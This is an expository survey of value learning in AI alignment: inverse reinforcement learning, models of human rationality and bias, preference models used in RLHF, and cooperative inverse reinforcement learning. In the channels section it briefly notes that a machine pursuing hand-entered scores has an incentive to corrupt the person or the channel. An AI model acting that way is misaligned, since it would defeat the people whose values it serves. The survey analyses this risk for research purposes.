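# The model of the human in value learning from demonstration and learning by teaching

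## What a machine must assume to learn values from a person

Value learning is the part of AI alignment research that studies how a machine can find out what a person wants from what the person does, what the person says, or how the person responds to advice. The field exists because goals are hard to write down. In chess, a machine can train against a score of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Cleaning a table and scrambling an egg have no comparable score, an example that Rawat and Rust (2026) repeat in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, their survey of how economists and computer scientists infer preferences. Writing a score for everything a person cares about is even harder.

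A machine cannot observe a person's values directly. If it sees someone take a slice of cake, it cannot tell whether they are glad to have it or are giving in after resolving to stop. To infer values from behaviour, the machine has to assume something about how the person's values lead to what they do. This assumption is the human model, which many papers call the behavioural model. In most systems, the designer chooses it before the machine has observed anyone.

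### Rewards, policies and regret

In the mathematics of the field, a reward function stands for the person's values: it is a rule that gives each outcome or action a number. A policy is a rule that says what an agent does, or with what probability, in each situation. Both belong to a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard description of a problem in which one choice leads on to the next. An MDP consists of

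- the states the world can be in,
- the actions open to the agent,
- the probability that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state,
- a reward function, and
- a discount factor between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

For a driver going home, the state is the car's position on the road network, the action is the next turn, and the reward function might subtract points for each minute and steep hill and add points for scenery. An action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted rewards that follow, so a driver who cares about scenery may sensibly take an ugly street to reach a pretty road.

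Reinforcement learning searches for the policy that collects the most reward under a given reward function. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the first IRL algorithms in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), which assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal. Even under that assumption, they found that many reward functions fit any given behaviour. A reward function that is zero everywhere fits all behaviour, because it makes every action equally good. To choose among the candidates, Ng and Russell used a rule of thumb, preferring reward functions under which the observed policy outperformed other policies by the widest margin. The question of identifiability is whether unlimited data would single out the true reward function.

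The method works at scale when people are competent and the domain is narrow. A team working with Google Maps data fitted a route preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. Rawat and Rust believe this is the largest published application.

Regret is the reward an agent would have collected had it known the truth from the start, minus the reward it did collect. If someone values fruit one unit more than cake, and a machine brings them cake every day for 100 days, the machine's regret is 100. An agent that learns well still loses some reward at first, but its average regret per day shrinks towards zero.

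### Where the human model enters

Bayes' rule shows exactly where the assumption sits. Write R for a candidate reward function. Then

P(R | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | R) × P(R).

The term on the left is the quantity the machine is computing, which is how plausible R is given the record. The last term, the prior, is how plausible R was before the machine observed anything. The middle term, the likelihood, is the probability that a person with values R would behave in this way. This term is the human model, a claim about people that the machine needs before it can draw any conclusion from the record.

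Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put IRL into this form. They assumed that the observed person is trying to maximise total reward, follows a policy that does not change over time, and picks better actions exponentially more often. This last assumption is now called Boltzmann rationality, and its parameter, usually written β, describes how reliable the person is. The person chooses at random when β = 0, and mistakes become rare as β grows.

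Suppose a machine observes a person choosing cake over fruit. It considers two hypotheses, "values cake" and "values fruit", and starts with equal belief in each. Under either hypothesis, the option the person values is worth one unit more than the other. In the first human model, the person is near-rational and, with β = 2, picks the option they value e² ≈ 7.4 times as often as the other, or about 88% of the time. In the second, temptation leads the person to choose cake 90% of the time, whatever they value. In the third, the person reliably does the opposite of what they value, picking the option they value only 12% of the time.

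| Human model | Chance of taking cake if the person values cake | Chance of taking cake if the person values fruit | Belief in "values cake" after one slice | After three slices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-rational, β = 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.998 |
| Temptation wins 90% of the time | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Does the opposite | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.002 |

The observation is the same in every row. With each further slice, the first and last rows move further apart, while the middle one stays the same. The machine also could not tell from the record which row to use. With equal priors, the near-rational and contrary models give any sequence of choices the same overall probability, so neither ever predicts better than the other.

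This difference changes what the machine does. Ramachandran and Amir proved that a machine unsure of the reward function minimises its expected loss by acting on the average of the candidate reward functions, weighted by its beliefs. Under the near-rational model, that average is higher for cake, so the machine serves cake. Under the contrary model, it serves fruit. Under the temptation model, the averages for cake and fruit are equal, so the machine has learned nothing from watching.

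People commonly give in to temptation, so their choices don't always show what they prefer. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, applied two kinds of human model to the same three short walks through a small town. The walker ended up at a donut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. Under a model without temptation, the walker appeared to prefer donuts, and the visit to the café had to be treated as noise. The other model allowed for hyperbolic discounting, a pattern in which people give disproportionate weight to immediate rewards. For example, someone takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, yet prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. Under that model, a person can set out for the café, pass the donut shop and give in. The resulting probability that the walker really preferred the café was 0.59, which only slightly favors the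 café over the donut shop.

Steinhardt and Evans simulated a procrastinator, Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious paper and leaves it until the last day. After she has waited six days, a model that assumes she acts optimally apart from random noise assigns a very high probability to her not caring enough about the paper to justify the work. A model that allows for hyperbolic discounting never assigns a high probability to this.

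The human model also settles how much there is to learn. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, studied a machine that watches someone who is still discovering their own tastes, such as a viewer trying out film genres. They needed some assumption about how the viewer chooses and learns before they could prove any guarantee at all, and they compared two. Suppose first only that the viewer's average regret shrinks to zero. Then the machine can learn which option is best, simply by copying the latest choice, but no algorithm can be sure of recovering how much the viewer values the rest. Suppose instead that the viewer settles into Boltzmann rationality with a known β. Then the mistakes carry information, because their frequency depends on how much they cost. Someone who takes cake 88% of the time at β = 2 must value it about one unit above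 fruit. (At β = 4 the same record would mean half a unit, so the figure is only as good as the assumed β.)

Designers can't expect to get this model exactly right. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) observe that most IRL algorithms treat behaviour as either optimal or noisily optimal in one of two standard ways. They note that a full account of how preferences produce behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science and behavioural psychology. They call a mismatch between the assumed model and the real person misspecification, and consider some of it unavoidable outside very narrow domains.

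### Copying the person instead

A machine can avoid the problem by not inferring values. Imitation learning fits a policy to pairs of situations and actions and, as Rawat and Rust note, does not assume that the actions were optimal. If a person takes cake nine times in ten, an imitator trained on those choices does the same. In *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) distinguish learning how an expert solves a task from learning why the expert acts that way. Skalse and Abate point out that when engineers use IRL only as a step towards better imitation, it hardly matters whether the inferred preferences are the true ones.

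Imitation transfers poorly to new situations. If a road closes, a machine that has learned what the driver cares about can work out a new route, while a machine that has learned only the driver's usual turns depends on its training having covered something similar.

The larger loss is that the machine has no principled way to do better than the person. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argues that a more accurate model is always better for imitation, and that perfect accuracy leads "exactly to human mimicry and no farther". To improve on someone, a machine has to separate the behaviour it should keep from the mistakes it should discard, and a model of human error lets it do this. Christiano therefore sees modelling error as the main task of IRL, and he doubts that an error model is any easier to write down than a complete model of human behaviour.

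Imitators sometimes outperform the people they copy. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained a model to predict moves in chess transcripts and found that it could sometimes play better than every player in the data. It did so when sampling at low temperature, which means nearly always choosing the move the model rates most probable. If many players err in different ways, their errors cancel out and the most common move is a good one. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, reproduced the effect with simulated experts who each knew only a fifth of a set of facts. A model that learned from 100 of them answered more than 80% of the questions correctly. Abreu and colleagues also describe two other ways a model can outperform its experts. Experts may write mostly about what they know, so that the model learns each subject from the right people.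 The model may also combine facts that no single expert held together.

So imitation can sometimes do better than the person imitated. But errors cancel out only when they are independent. Abreu and colleagues accept that real people often share misconceptions, and people share temptations too. If nine people in ten take cake they would rather have refused, the majority choice is cake, and an imitator has no grounds for treating it as a mistake.

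### Four channels for learning values

Watching a person is only one way to learn their values. Vanessa Kosoy, who studies AI alignment using the mathematics of learning, distinguishes four ways.

- Formal communication uses a code whose meaning the designers fixed in advance. The person might supply a complete reward function, enter a score by hand, or judge hypothetical cases. Complete specifications are hard because values are complicated. Scores entered by hand have a different weakness: if something corrupts the person or the channel, the score no longer tracks the values, and a machine that pursues the score has an incentive to bring the corruption about.
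- Informal communication uses natural language, or some other medium whose meaning the machine has to learn.
- Demonstration is the case of the cake and the donut shop. The machine observes a person pursuing their values and infers the values from the behaviour.
- Reverse engineering starts from a full specification of the person, for example an uploaded brain. Kosoy thinks it probably unrealistic and keeps it mainly as a thought experiment for testing definitions of imperfect rationality.

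To learn values from what a person does or says, a machine needs some model of that person. A score entered by hand is informative only if people give high scores to what they value, and a sentence is informative only if the machine knows how people's words relate to their wishes. The machine would still need a model even if it had complete knowledge of the person's behaviour. Christiano's "easy goal inference problem" is to find a reasonable approximation of what someone wants, given unlimited computing power and a table of what that person would do after any sequence of observations. He considers it wide open.

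Kosoy's own proposal, learning by teaching (LBT), combines demonstration with informal communication. The machine advises a person and learns from how the person's behaviour changes. "Teaching" here refers to the machine teaching the person, though people usually speak of a human teaching a machine.

### The views and what divides them

Proposals for value learning differ mainly in how they model the person. The most common approach treats people as almost rational and adds known errors, such as giving in to temptation. Another assumes that people who know a machine is watching choose their actions to teach it. Delegation relies on a trusted advisor who can act in the machine's place and avoids irreversible mistakes. Learning by teaching assumes less skill when people act unaided, but it does assume that they act well after good advice. Other researchers would ask the person directly, or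 derive values from a general theory of what an agent is.

These views differ on three questions. Can a machine learn the model of the human from behaviour, or must someone supply it? How wrong can the model be before the inferred values stop being useful? And what happens to the inference when the machine can change the person it is learning from, or control what that person sees?

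## Assuming that people act almost rationally, with known errors added

Most researchers in value learning start by assuming that a person knows what they want and mostly pursues it. They model how such a person would choose, allowing for random mistakes, and then add specific mistakes that psychologists have documented, such as putting off dull work.

The case for first assuming that people act almost rationally is strong. Behaviour is evidence about values only so far as people act on their values, and in ordinary life they mostly do: commuters get home, and shoppers buy food they will eat. A model of someone pursuing a goal also applies to new situations, such as the closed road in the earlier example. *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, 2010) applied a model of this type to more than 100,000 miles of taxi driving and to weeks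 of people walking indoors. The approach also does not require a complete theory of human psychology. When people depart from rationality in a regular way, researchers can add that departure to the model and keep the rest.

### The three standard models

All three models use Q(s, a), the total discounted reward a person can expect after taking action a in state s. Q* is that total if the person acts perfectly from then on.

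- Optimality: the person takes only actions with the highest Q*(s, a).
- Boltzmann rationality: P(a | s) = exp(β Q*(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q*(s, b)), where the sum runs over every action b open to the person.
- Maximum causal entropy: P(a | s) = exp(Q_soft(s, a)) / Σ exp(Q_soft(s, b)). Here Q_soft(s, a) is the immediate reward plus the discounted average of V_soft in the next state, and V_soft(s) = log Σ exp(Q_soft(s, b)).

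The simplest assumption is that people act optimally, but it is also the most brittle. It gives mistakes zero probability, so a single mistake rules out the true reward function. Boltzmann rationality allows for mistakes, and its parameter β sets how often they happen. The table shows the probability that a person picks the better of two options.

| β | Better by 0.1 units | Better by 1 unit | Better by 3 units |
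|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 52% | 73% | 95% |
| 2 | 55% | 88% | 99.8% |
| 5 | 62% | 99.3% | over 99.9% |
| −2 | 45% | 12% | 0.2% |

The more reward a mistake would lose, the less often the person makes it. At β = 2, the person picks the worse of two options almost half the time when it is worse by 0.1 units, and about once in 400 decisions when it is worse by three units. A negative β describes someone who tends to pick the worse option, like the contrary cake-eater in the earlier example. Behaviour depends only on β multiplied by the reward, so it can't distinguish a reliable person with mild preferences from an erratic person with strong ones.

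Psychologists and economists have used the same formula since the 1950s, under the name Luce-Shepard choice rule. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, offer a justification for it that starts from Herbert Simon's idea that people satisfice, meaning they settle for something good enough. Suppose a designer knows only that someone's average reward falls short of the best possible by an amount ε. Many patterns of choice would fit. For example, if three snacks are worth 2, 1 and 0, and a person's choices average 1.575, then ε = 0.425. The person might take the best snack 79% of the time, the worst 21%, and never the middle one. Or they might take the three snacks 67%, 24% and 9% of the time, which is what the Boltzmann formula gives for β = 1.

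Both patterns have the same average, but the Boltzmann pattern has the highest entropy of any pattern with that average. Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are, so choosing the pattern with the highest entropy means assuming as little as possible beyond what the designer knows. The other pattern includes an aversion to the middle snack, for which there is no evidence. Each shortfall ε corresponds to exactly one β, and a smaller ε means a larger β.

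That is a good reason to use the formula when a designer knows only how bad someone's mistakes are on average, but it isn't evidence that real mistakes follow the curve. If the designer also knows that the person reaches for cake out of habit, the same principle leads to a different model.

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010) used a related approach in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*. They measured the average features of a set of demonstrations (for a driver, these might be minutes and hills per trip) and, among the policies that reproduce those averages, looked for the one with the highest entropy. "Causal" means that a choice may depend on what has already happened, but not on chance events still to come. They proved that this policy has the smallest worst-case prediction loss when a forecaster has only the averages to work from.

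Maximum causal entropy differs from Boltzmann rationality in how it values the future. Suppose the left road leads to one café worth 1 unit, and the right road to a junction with two cafés worth 1 unit each. A Boltzmann chooser values both roads at 1 unit and takes each half the time. Under maximum causal entropy, the left road is worth 1 and the right road log(e + e) ≈ 1.69, so the person turns right two times in three. In effect, the model gives equal probability to complete routes with equal rewards, and two of the three routes here go right. Replacing the log-sum in V_soft with an ordinary maximum gives the calculation for optimal behaviour.

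A helicopter simulation shows why it helps to allow for noise. Ziebart and colleagues added noise to the actions of a controller that hovered optimally, and recorded five flights of 100 steps each. A method that looked for a cost function under which these flights were optimal did badly, because no such function existed. The maximum causal entropy method recovered a cost function from the same flights, and a controller optimised for it hovered at least as well as the demonstrator, and often better. So a model of error can let a machine do better than the person it learns from. The errors in this test were random noise, though, which is the easiest type for such a model to handle.

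### Comparisons and corrections as choices

People reveal what they want in more ways than by demonstrating it. They compare two results, push a robot's arm out of the way, or switch the robot off. Jeon and colleagues treat all of these as reward-rational choices: the person picks from a set of options, and picks better options exponentially more often. For an option c,

P(c | r) ∝ exp(β r(ψ(c))).

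The grounding function ψ translates each option into robot behaviour. It is needed because a push or a sentence has no reward of its own, but the motion it leads to does. To interpret a new type of signal, a designer has to supply a set of options and a grounding.

| What the person does | Options they are assumed to have | What the choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrates a route | Every possible route | The route itself |
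| Compares two clips | The two clips | The clip they pick |
| Pushes the robot's arm | Every possible push | The planned motion, bent smoothly through the new position |
| Switches the robot off | Switching it off or doing nothing | The motion so far, followed by standing still |
| Rewards or punishes | Reward or punishment | The robot's motion for a reward, the motion the person expected for a punishment |

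Some signals are more informative than others. Suppose a robot can reach a goal by crossing a rug or by going round it. If a person compares two routes that both end at the goal, the robot can learn about the value of avoiding the rug, but not about the value of the goal. It can learn about both from a demonstration, because the person could also have gone somewhere else. The same reasoning applies to language. "Do not go into the water" is consistent with standing still, but a person who wanted the robot to stand still would have asked for that.

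With a single formula, a machine can also combine signals. If they are independent once the reward function is fixed, it multiplies their probabilities. In simulated grid worlds, Jeon and colleagues found that demonstrations narrowed down the candidate reward functions fastest at first, and that comparisons became more useful later for fine-tuning. The simulated people never made mistakes, so this is a measure of what each signal is worth if the human model is right. (It also takes for granted that people demonstrate by simply pursuing the goal, while someone who knows that a robot is learning from them may choose a more instructive route.)

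The assumed set of options is a weak point because, for most signals, nobody can observe the actual set. Jeon and colleagues warn that a designer may assume the wrong set and so infer a worse reward function. Researchers call this choice set misspecification. The essay *Introduction to choice set misspecification in reward* describes it as a mismatch between the options a person could have considered and the options the robot assumes they considered.

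Steinhardt and Evans raise the same difficulty about actions in general. If a machine wrongly treats the stairs as an option for someone, it may infer that they prefer the lift. It can also be unclear what counts as an action. In one of their examples, someone attacks a pilot, who hits back by reflex. Whether the blow is evidence about the pilot's values depends on what went on in the pilot's mind beforehand, which a video doesn't show. A designer who runs the video through a standard action classifier decides without noticing whether the blow counts as an action, and the learning algorithm has no data that could correct that decision.

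### Do people judge outcomes or decisions?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train language models, relies on the same formula. People compare two pieces of behaviour, and engineers fit a reward function that makes the recorded preferences as probable as possible. The usual human model adds up the reward within each clip:

P(prefer clip 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(sum for clip 2 − sum for clip 1)).

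This is reward-rational choice with two options and β = 1. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) argues that people do not judge clips this way. In one example, a robot loses one point for each step until it reaches its goal. One clip shows two steps towards the goal and another shows two steps away from it. Both add up to −2, so the usual model predicts an even split, although nearly everyone would prefer the first. In another example, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends just before the crash, while a second clip shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The usual model predicts that people will prefer the first clip, because the scrape loses points and the crash has not happened yet.

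On their alternative, people judge a clip by its regret, meaning how much the behaviour in it loses compared with the best possible behaviour from the same starting point. When actions have certain effects,

regret = V*(start) − [sum of rewards in the clip + V*(end)],

where V* is the most reward still obtainable from a state. The clip with two steps towards the goal has a regret of 0. The clip with two steps away has a regret of 4, because the robot has wasted two steps and needs two more to undo them. Putting regret into the formula in place of the summed reward, with the sign reversed, gives a 98% chance that a person prefers the first clip.

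When actions have uncertain effects, the regret model also removes luck from the judgement. For example, a person who judges by regret prefers a clip in which someone sensibly keeps their money to one in which someone buys a lottery ticket and wins, whereas a person who judges by summed reward prefers the clip with the win.

The two models also differ in what a machine can learn from them. Knox and colleagues proved that an unlimited supply of regret-based preferences is enough to identify a reward function with the same best policies as the true one. Summed-reward preferences do not guarantee this when people answer without noise, when clips of different lengths are possible from the same state, or when each clip shows a single step. In the single-step case, the guarantee is missing because the comparison gives no information about how much the person cares about later rewards. Knox and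 colleagues then collected real people's preferences in a grid world. The regret model predicted these better, and the reward functions it produced led to better policies.

Judging by regret requires people to recognise the best course of action, and Knox and colleagues accept that people are less likely to do so where they lack expertise. They also suspect that people can judge either outcomes or decisions, and that training or interface design can push them towards one or the other, which would give the designer some control over the human model.

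*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) gives a possible reason why the usual model works in practice even if it fits people badly. If people judge by regret but engineers assume they judge by summed reward, the engineers learn an approximation of the advantage function, A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s), and mistake it for the reward function. The best action always has zero advantage and any other action has negative advantage, so an agent that treats advantage as reward still takes the best action everywhere.

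If errors in the approximation give a positive total to a sequence of steps that returns to its starting point, an agent may collect more reward by repeating that loop than by finishing its task. Knox and colleagues found a way to reduce this type of error, but they consider it simpler and better to pick the action with the highest estimated advantage, without further training.

They apply the same reading to language models. Engineers who fine-tune a chatbot usually train it to maximise the score of each reply on its own, ignoring later turns of the conversation. This is hard to defend if the score is a reward, but it makes sense if the score is an advantage, because an advantage already accounts for the later turns.

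So a mistaken human model can still lead to good behaviour. This is less reassuring if the goal is to learn the person's values, because an advantage function depends on the layout of its environment. If a road closes and the best turn changes, the old advantages still favour the old turn.

### Adding particular mistakes

Temptation pushes people the same way every time, so random noise describes it poorly. Models of hyperbolic discounting capture this by dividing a reward by 1 + k × delay, where k is how impatient the person is. The person's ranking of two options can then flip as the nearer one approaches.

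How the person acts depends on whether they foresee the flip. Suppose a walker assigns a value of 11 to a meal at a vegetarian café and 6 to a donut, with k = 1 per block. The donut shop is two blocks away, on the shorter route to the café. The café is three blocks away by that route and four by a detour that avoids the shop.

| Option | Value at the start | Value at the donut shop |
|---|---|---|
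| Donut | 6 / 3 = 2.0 | 6 / 1 = 6.0 |
| Café by the short street | 11 / 4 = 2.75 | 11 / 2 = 5.5 |
| Café by the detour | 11 / 5 = 2.2 | – |

A naive planner expects to keep feeling as they do now. They take the short street because that plan has the highest value at the start, 2.75, but when they arrive at the shop the donut is worth more, and they eat it. A sophisticated planner foresees that the short street would lead to eating a donut worth 2.0, so they take the detour, worth 2.2, and reach the café.

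The two planners value the café and the donut equally, but assuming that they are near-rational leads to wrong conclusions about both. Under that assumption, the naive planner appears to prefer donuts, and the sophisticated planner appears to enjoy the longer street or to walk at random. A machine that allows for hyperbolic discounting therefore has to consider both types of planner as well as different degrees of impatience.

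In Steinhardt and Evans's simulation of Alice the procrastinator, the near-rational model's estimate of how much she cared jumped back to roughly its starting value when she finally wrote her paper. Without noise, a rational agent would do the work at once or never, so the model could explain the delay only by treating Alice's behavior as very random all along. Nine days of observations therefore provided almost no information about how much she cared.

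People also act on beliefs, which a machine cannot observe either. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who walks to a café that has already closed. Under a model that assumes full knowledge, the walk must have another motive, such as wanting a stroll. Someone who takes a drug that does not work may believe that it works, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want the side effects, and each explanation implies different preferences.

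Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, model one type of false belief, a mistaken idea of what one's own actions will do. They assume that a person acts almost optimally for the world as the person imagines it. Their method first finds the imagined physics that best explains the person's attempts at tasks with known goals. It then uses that physics to interpret what the person does when the goal is unknown. They model the person's choices with the maximum causal entropy formula, using the imagined effects of each action in place of the real ones.

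One experiment used a simulated grid world with scrambled controls, so that a user who pressed "left" might move down. Standard IRL, which assumes that the user understands the controls, inferred the wrong rewards. The same algorithm recovered accurate rewards when the user's beliefs about the controls were estimated first. A method that estimated rewards and beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than this two-stage method.

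They also tested 12 people on Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The players crashed often and seemed to underestimate gravity. A slower version of the game's physics best explained their play. The machine then helped them by working out where each keypress would have taken the craft in that slower game and choosing the action in the real game that came closest to the same result. Each participant played 45 rounds with this help and 45 without, in an order that varied between participants. With help, they landed significantly more often and crashed significantly less. On a scale of 1 to 7, their average agreement that the craft carried out their intended actions was 5.25 with help and 2.75 without.

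The study supports the idea that beliefs explain some mistakes better than noise does, but the evidence is not conclusive. Assistance cut the average speed of the craft by 30%, and a slower craft is probably easier to land whatever the player believes. Nobody could check the inferred beliefs against the real ones. The researchers suggest that people may instead know the true physics but plan with a simpler version to save effort. The human study also tested whether the machine could help, not whether it could recover rewards, which was tested only in simulation. The largest limitation is that the first stage needs tasks with known goals, which are easy to arrange in a game but much harder to arrange for the things a person cares about most.

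### A person who is still learning

The models so far describe someone whose habits and beliefs stay the same. Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead model a person who acts repeatedly, sees the reward each time and improves. The machine observes only the actions and has to estimate the person's reward function after each one.

Their weaker assumption is that the person's total regret after T choices is at most f(T), where f grows more slowly than T. If the machine copies the person's latest choice, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the machine's total regret is at most 1 + f(T), because being one step behind the person adds at most 1 to its regret. When the situation varies, the machine copies the person's latest choice in the same situation, and the bound becomes the number of situations plus f(T).

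The machine cannot count on learning more than a person's favourite, as a simple example proves. A film viewer who watches a thriller every night has no regret if they enjoy only thrillers, and none if they enjoy every genre equally. The record is the same in both cases, so whatever the machine guesses, it will be badly wrong in at least one of them, however many nights it observes.

Under their other assumption, Boltzmann rationality with a known β, the person acts on estimates of the rewards that get closer to the truth over time. The machine can then work backwards from how often the person takes each action. If p(a) is the share of choices that went to action a, it estimates

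R(a) = (1/β) × [log p(a) − average of log p over all actions],

plus a constant that has no effect on choices. If the person's own total error grows like √T, the machine's total error grows only slightly faster, so its average error shrinks towards zero. The estimates begin once the person has tried every action at least once, and rare actions make the guarantee weaker.

The guarantee relies on the person making mistakes forever at a steady rate. A person who really learned would stop making them, and the machine would no longer learn about any option except the favourite. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that the Boltzmann formula represents an inability to optimise, not exploration, and that their learner ends up with perfect estimates of the rewards, which a person with limited abilities would not have.

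### Good predictions and wrong values

Each of these models corrects a known mistake. Steinhardt and Evans worry that other mistakes will go unnoticed, because a machine can predict people's behaviour well and still be wrong about their values.

The main example is a long-term plan. Someone does a boring task for 99 days in order to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A model with the right goal could predict all 100, but if it is slightly wrong about how the task leads to the goal, it may get two or three days wrong and score lower. A machine that selects models by accuracy would then choose the wrong one. The mistake becomes apparent when a shortcut to the goal appears, because the person takes it when the machine predicts that they will keep doing the boring task.

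The available data make this worse. Internet companies hold short records of many people but few long records of any one person. Even the long records leave out most of what people do offline. They might show a student reading course notes every night but not the exam, degree and job the student was reading for.

One reply is that rich enough data should favour the right model, because a student working towards an exam reads different pages, in a different order, from someone reading for pleasure. Steinhardt and Evans call this reasonable but point to a precedent in language modelling. Linguists have good reasons to think that sentences have a tree structure, yet models built on trees predicted the next word worse than models that treated text as a simple sequence. The structure mattered mostly in uncommon cases, which have little effect on an average score.

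The broader reply is that researchers can improve the models step by step. There is some support for this, since hyperbolic discounting accounts for Alice, a model of limited information accounts for the closed café, and imagined physics accounts for the crashed landers. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* lists adding detail by hand as one of two established ways to reduce error in the human model. The other is to learn the model from data, which has its own difficulties.

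Each mistake a model allows for, however, adds another way to explain the same behaviour, which makes it harder to identify the right explanation from the data. Reddy and colleagues found that several accounts of how their users imagined the physics explained their behaviour equally well, so they needed either many tasks with known goals or an assumption that beliefs stay close to reality. Some mistakes are also hard to describe. People forget some passwords and remember others, and Steinhardt and Evans note that a machine watching someone's keystrokes might infer that they like resetting them. Even a nearly correct model may not be good enough. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) concludes that very mild errors in the human model can cause very large errors in the inferred rewards.

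Better prediction cannot fix their hardest case, a long-term smoker named Bob. He would go on smoking even if a perfectly effective treatment were available, perhaps because he is in denial about his health or thinks he would start again anyway. A model on which Bob values smoking predicts his behavior correctly in a wide range of situations, including imaginary ones. People who know him might still say he does not value smoking, and would not want an assistant to offer him cigarettes. They are drawing on experience of addiction, which is hard to turn into a formula.

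Steinhardt and Evans suggest that machines might learn from the choices people make after more thought, expert advice or a trial period, since these may reflect their values better than everyday behaviour does. A machine would then need to predict what Bob would choose after careful reflection. This still requires a model of Bob, but the model assumes he is nearly rational only in the situations where that is most plausible.

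## Assuming that people demonstrate in order to teach

Someone who knows that a robot is learning from them has a reason to act differently. A person alone in a kitchen makes coffee the quick way. If a robot is watching and will make the coffee tomorrow, the person may also point out the spare filters and let the robot try, even if the first cup turns out badly. The models in the previous section mostly leave out this difference and treat people as if they were acting alone. Other researchers assume that the person acts partly to inform the machine, which lets the machine draw stronger conclusions from the same behaviour.

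### A game with one shared reward

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a game, now usually called CIRL or an assistance game. A person and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward. The game has the parts of an MDP, with three changes:

- the person and the robot each have their own set of actions,
- the reward depends on a parameter θ, which stands for what the person values, and
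- the person knows θ from the start, while the robot knows only how probable each value of θ is.

Both players see the state of the world and each other's actions. The robot's payoff is the person's actual reward, so a robot that learns that someone likes coffee will bring them coffee rather than want it for itself. The person teaches and the robot learns when doing so increases their shared reward, not because a rule requires it.

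Teaching can mean choosing an action that is worse for the task. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and the robot initially considers every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. The person first makes two items in any combination. The robot then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips, or 50 of each. Suppose θ = 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples, and suppose the robot assumes that the person makes whatever is worth most.

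| Person makes | Worth | Robot's estimate of θ | Robot makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 0.25 on average | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 0.5 | 50 of each | 50 | 51.00 |

By giving up 0.02 on their own turn, the person gains 4.1 on the robot's. In general, making two staples leads to a total of 92(1 − θ) and making one of each leads to 51, so the person should make one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92. Someone who ignored the robot would do so only at exactly 0.5. (The benefit here is small on average. If every θ is equally likely, teaching changes the person's choice about 11% of the time and raises the average total from 69 to 69.3.)

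Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a person steering a robot around a grid, after which the robot had to navigate alone from a random position. They compared two kinds of demonstration on 500 randomly chosen reward functions. An expert demonstrator went straight to the most valuable spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little beyond where that spot was. An instructive demonstrator also visited other valuable areas, and the robot then had lower regret. In both cases the robot used maximum-entropy IRL and did not account for being taught. It learned most when it assumed a moderate amount of noise, because a demonstration carries no information if behaviour is assumed to be random, and many reward functions predict the same path if behaviour is assumed to be perfect.

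### Solving the game requires an agreement

To interpret an action, the robot has to know when the person would take it. That depends on how the person expects the robot to respond, which depends on how the robot interprets actions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoid this regress by planning for both players at once. They imagine a coordinator who sees everything except θ. At each step, the coordinator gives the person a rule for what to do under each possible θ, and tells the robot which action to take. The coordinator then learns something about θ from the person's action.

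The coordinator faces a partially observed Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP in which the decision-maker cannot see the whole state and has to act on beliefs about it. Here the state consists of the state of the world and θ. Games with private information on both sides are usually much harder, because the coordinator also has to keep track of what each player has seen. In CIRL, θ is the only private information, so there is an optimal plan that depends only on the current state of the world and the robot's belief about θ.

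This simplifies the mathematics, but large POMDPs are still very hard to solve exactly, and realistic problems have many possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (2025), an attempt to scale the approach up, uses an environment with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

The more basic problem is that nobody can give a real person the coordinator's rules. The solution describes two rational players who coordinate perfectly before the person learns θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that programming both players this way is infeasible, although they think the solution might help train people to teach. Even two willing players can fail if they settle on different conventions. For example, a person could press a blue button to request a blue object and a red button to request a red one, or the other way round, and either code works only if the robot uses the same one.

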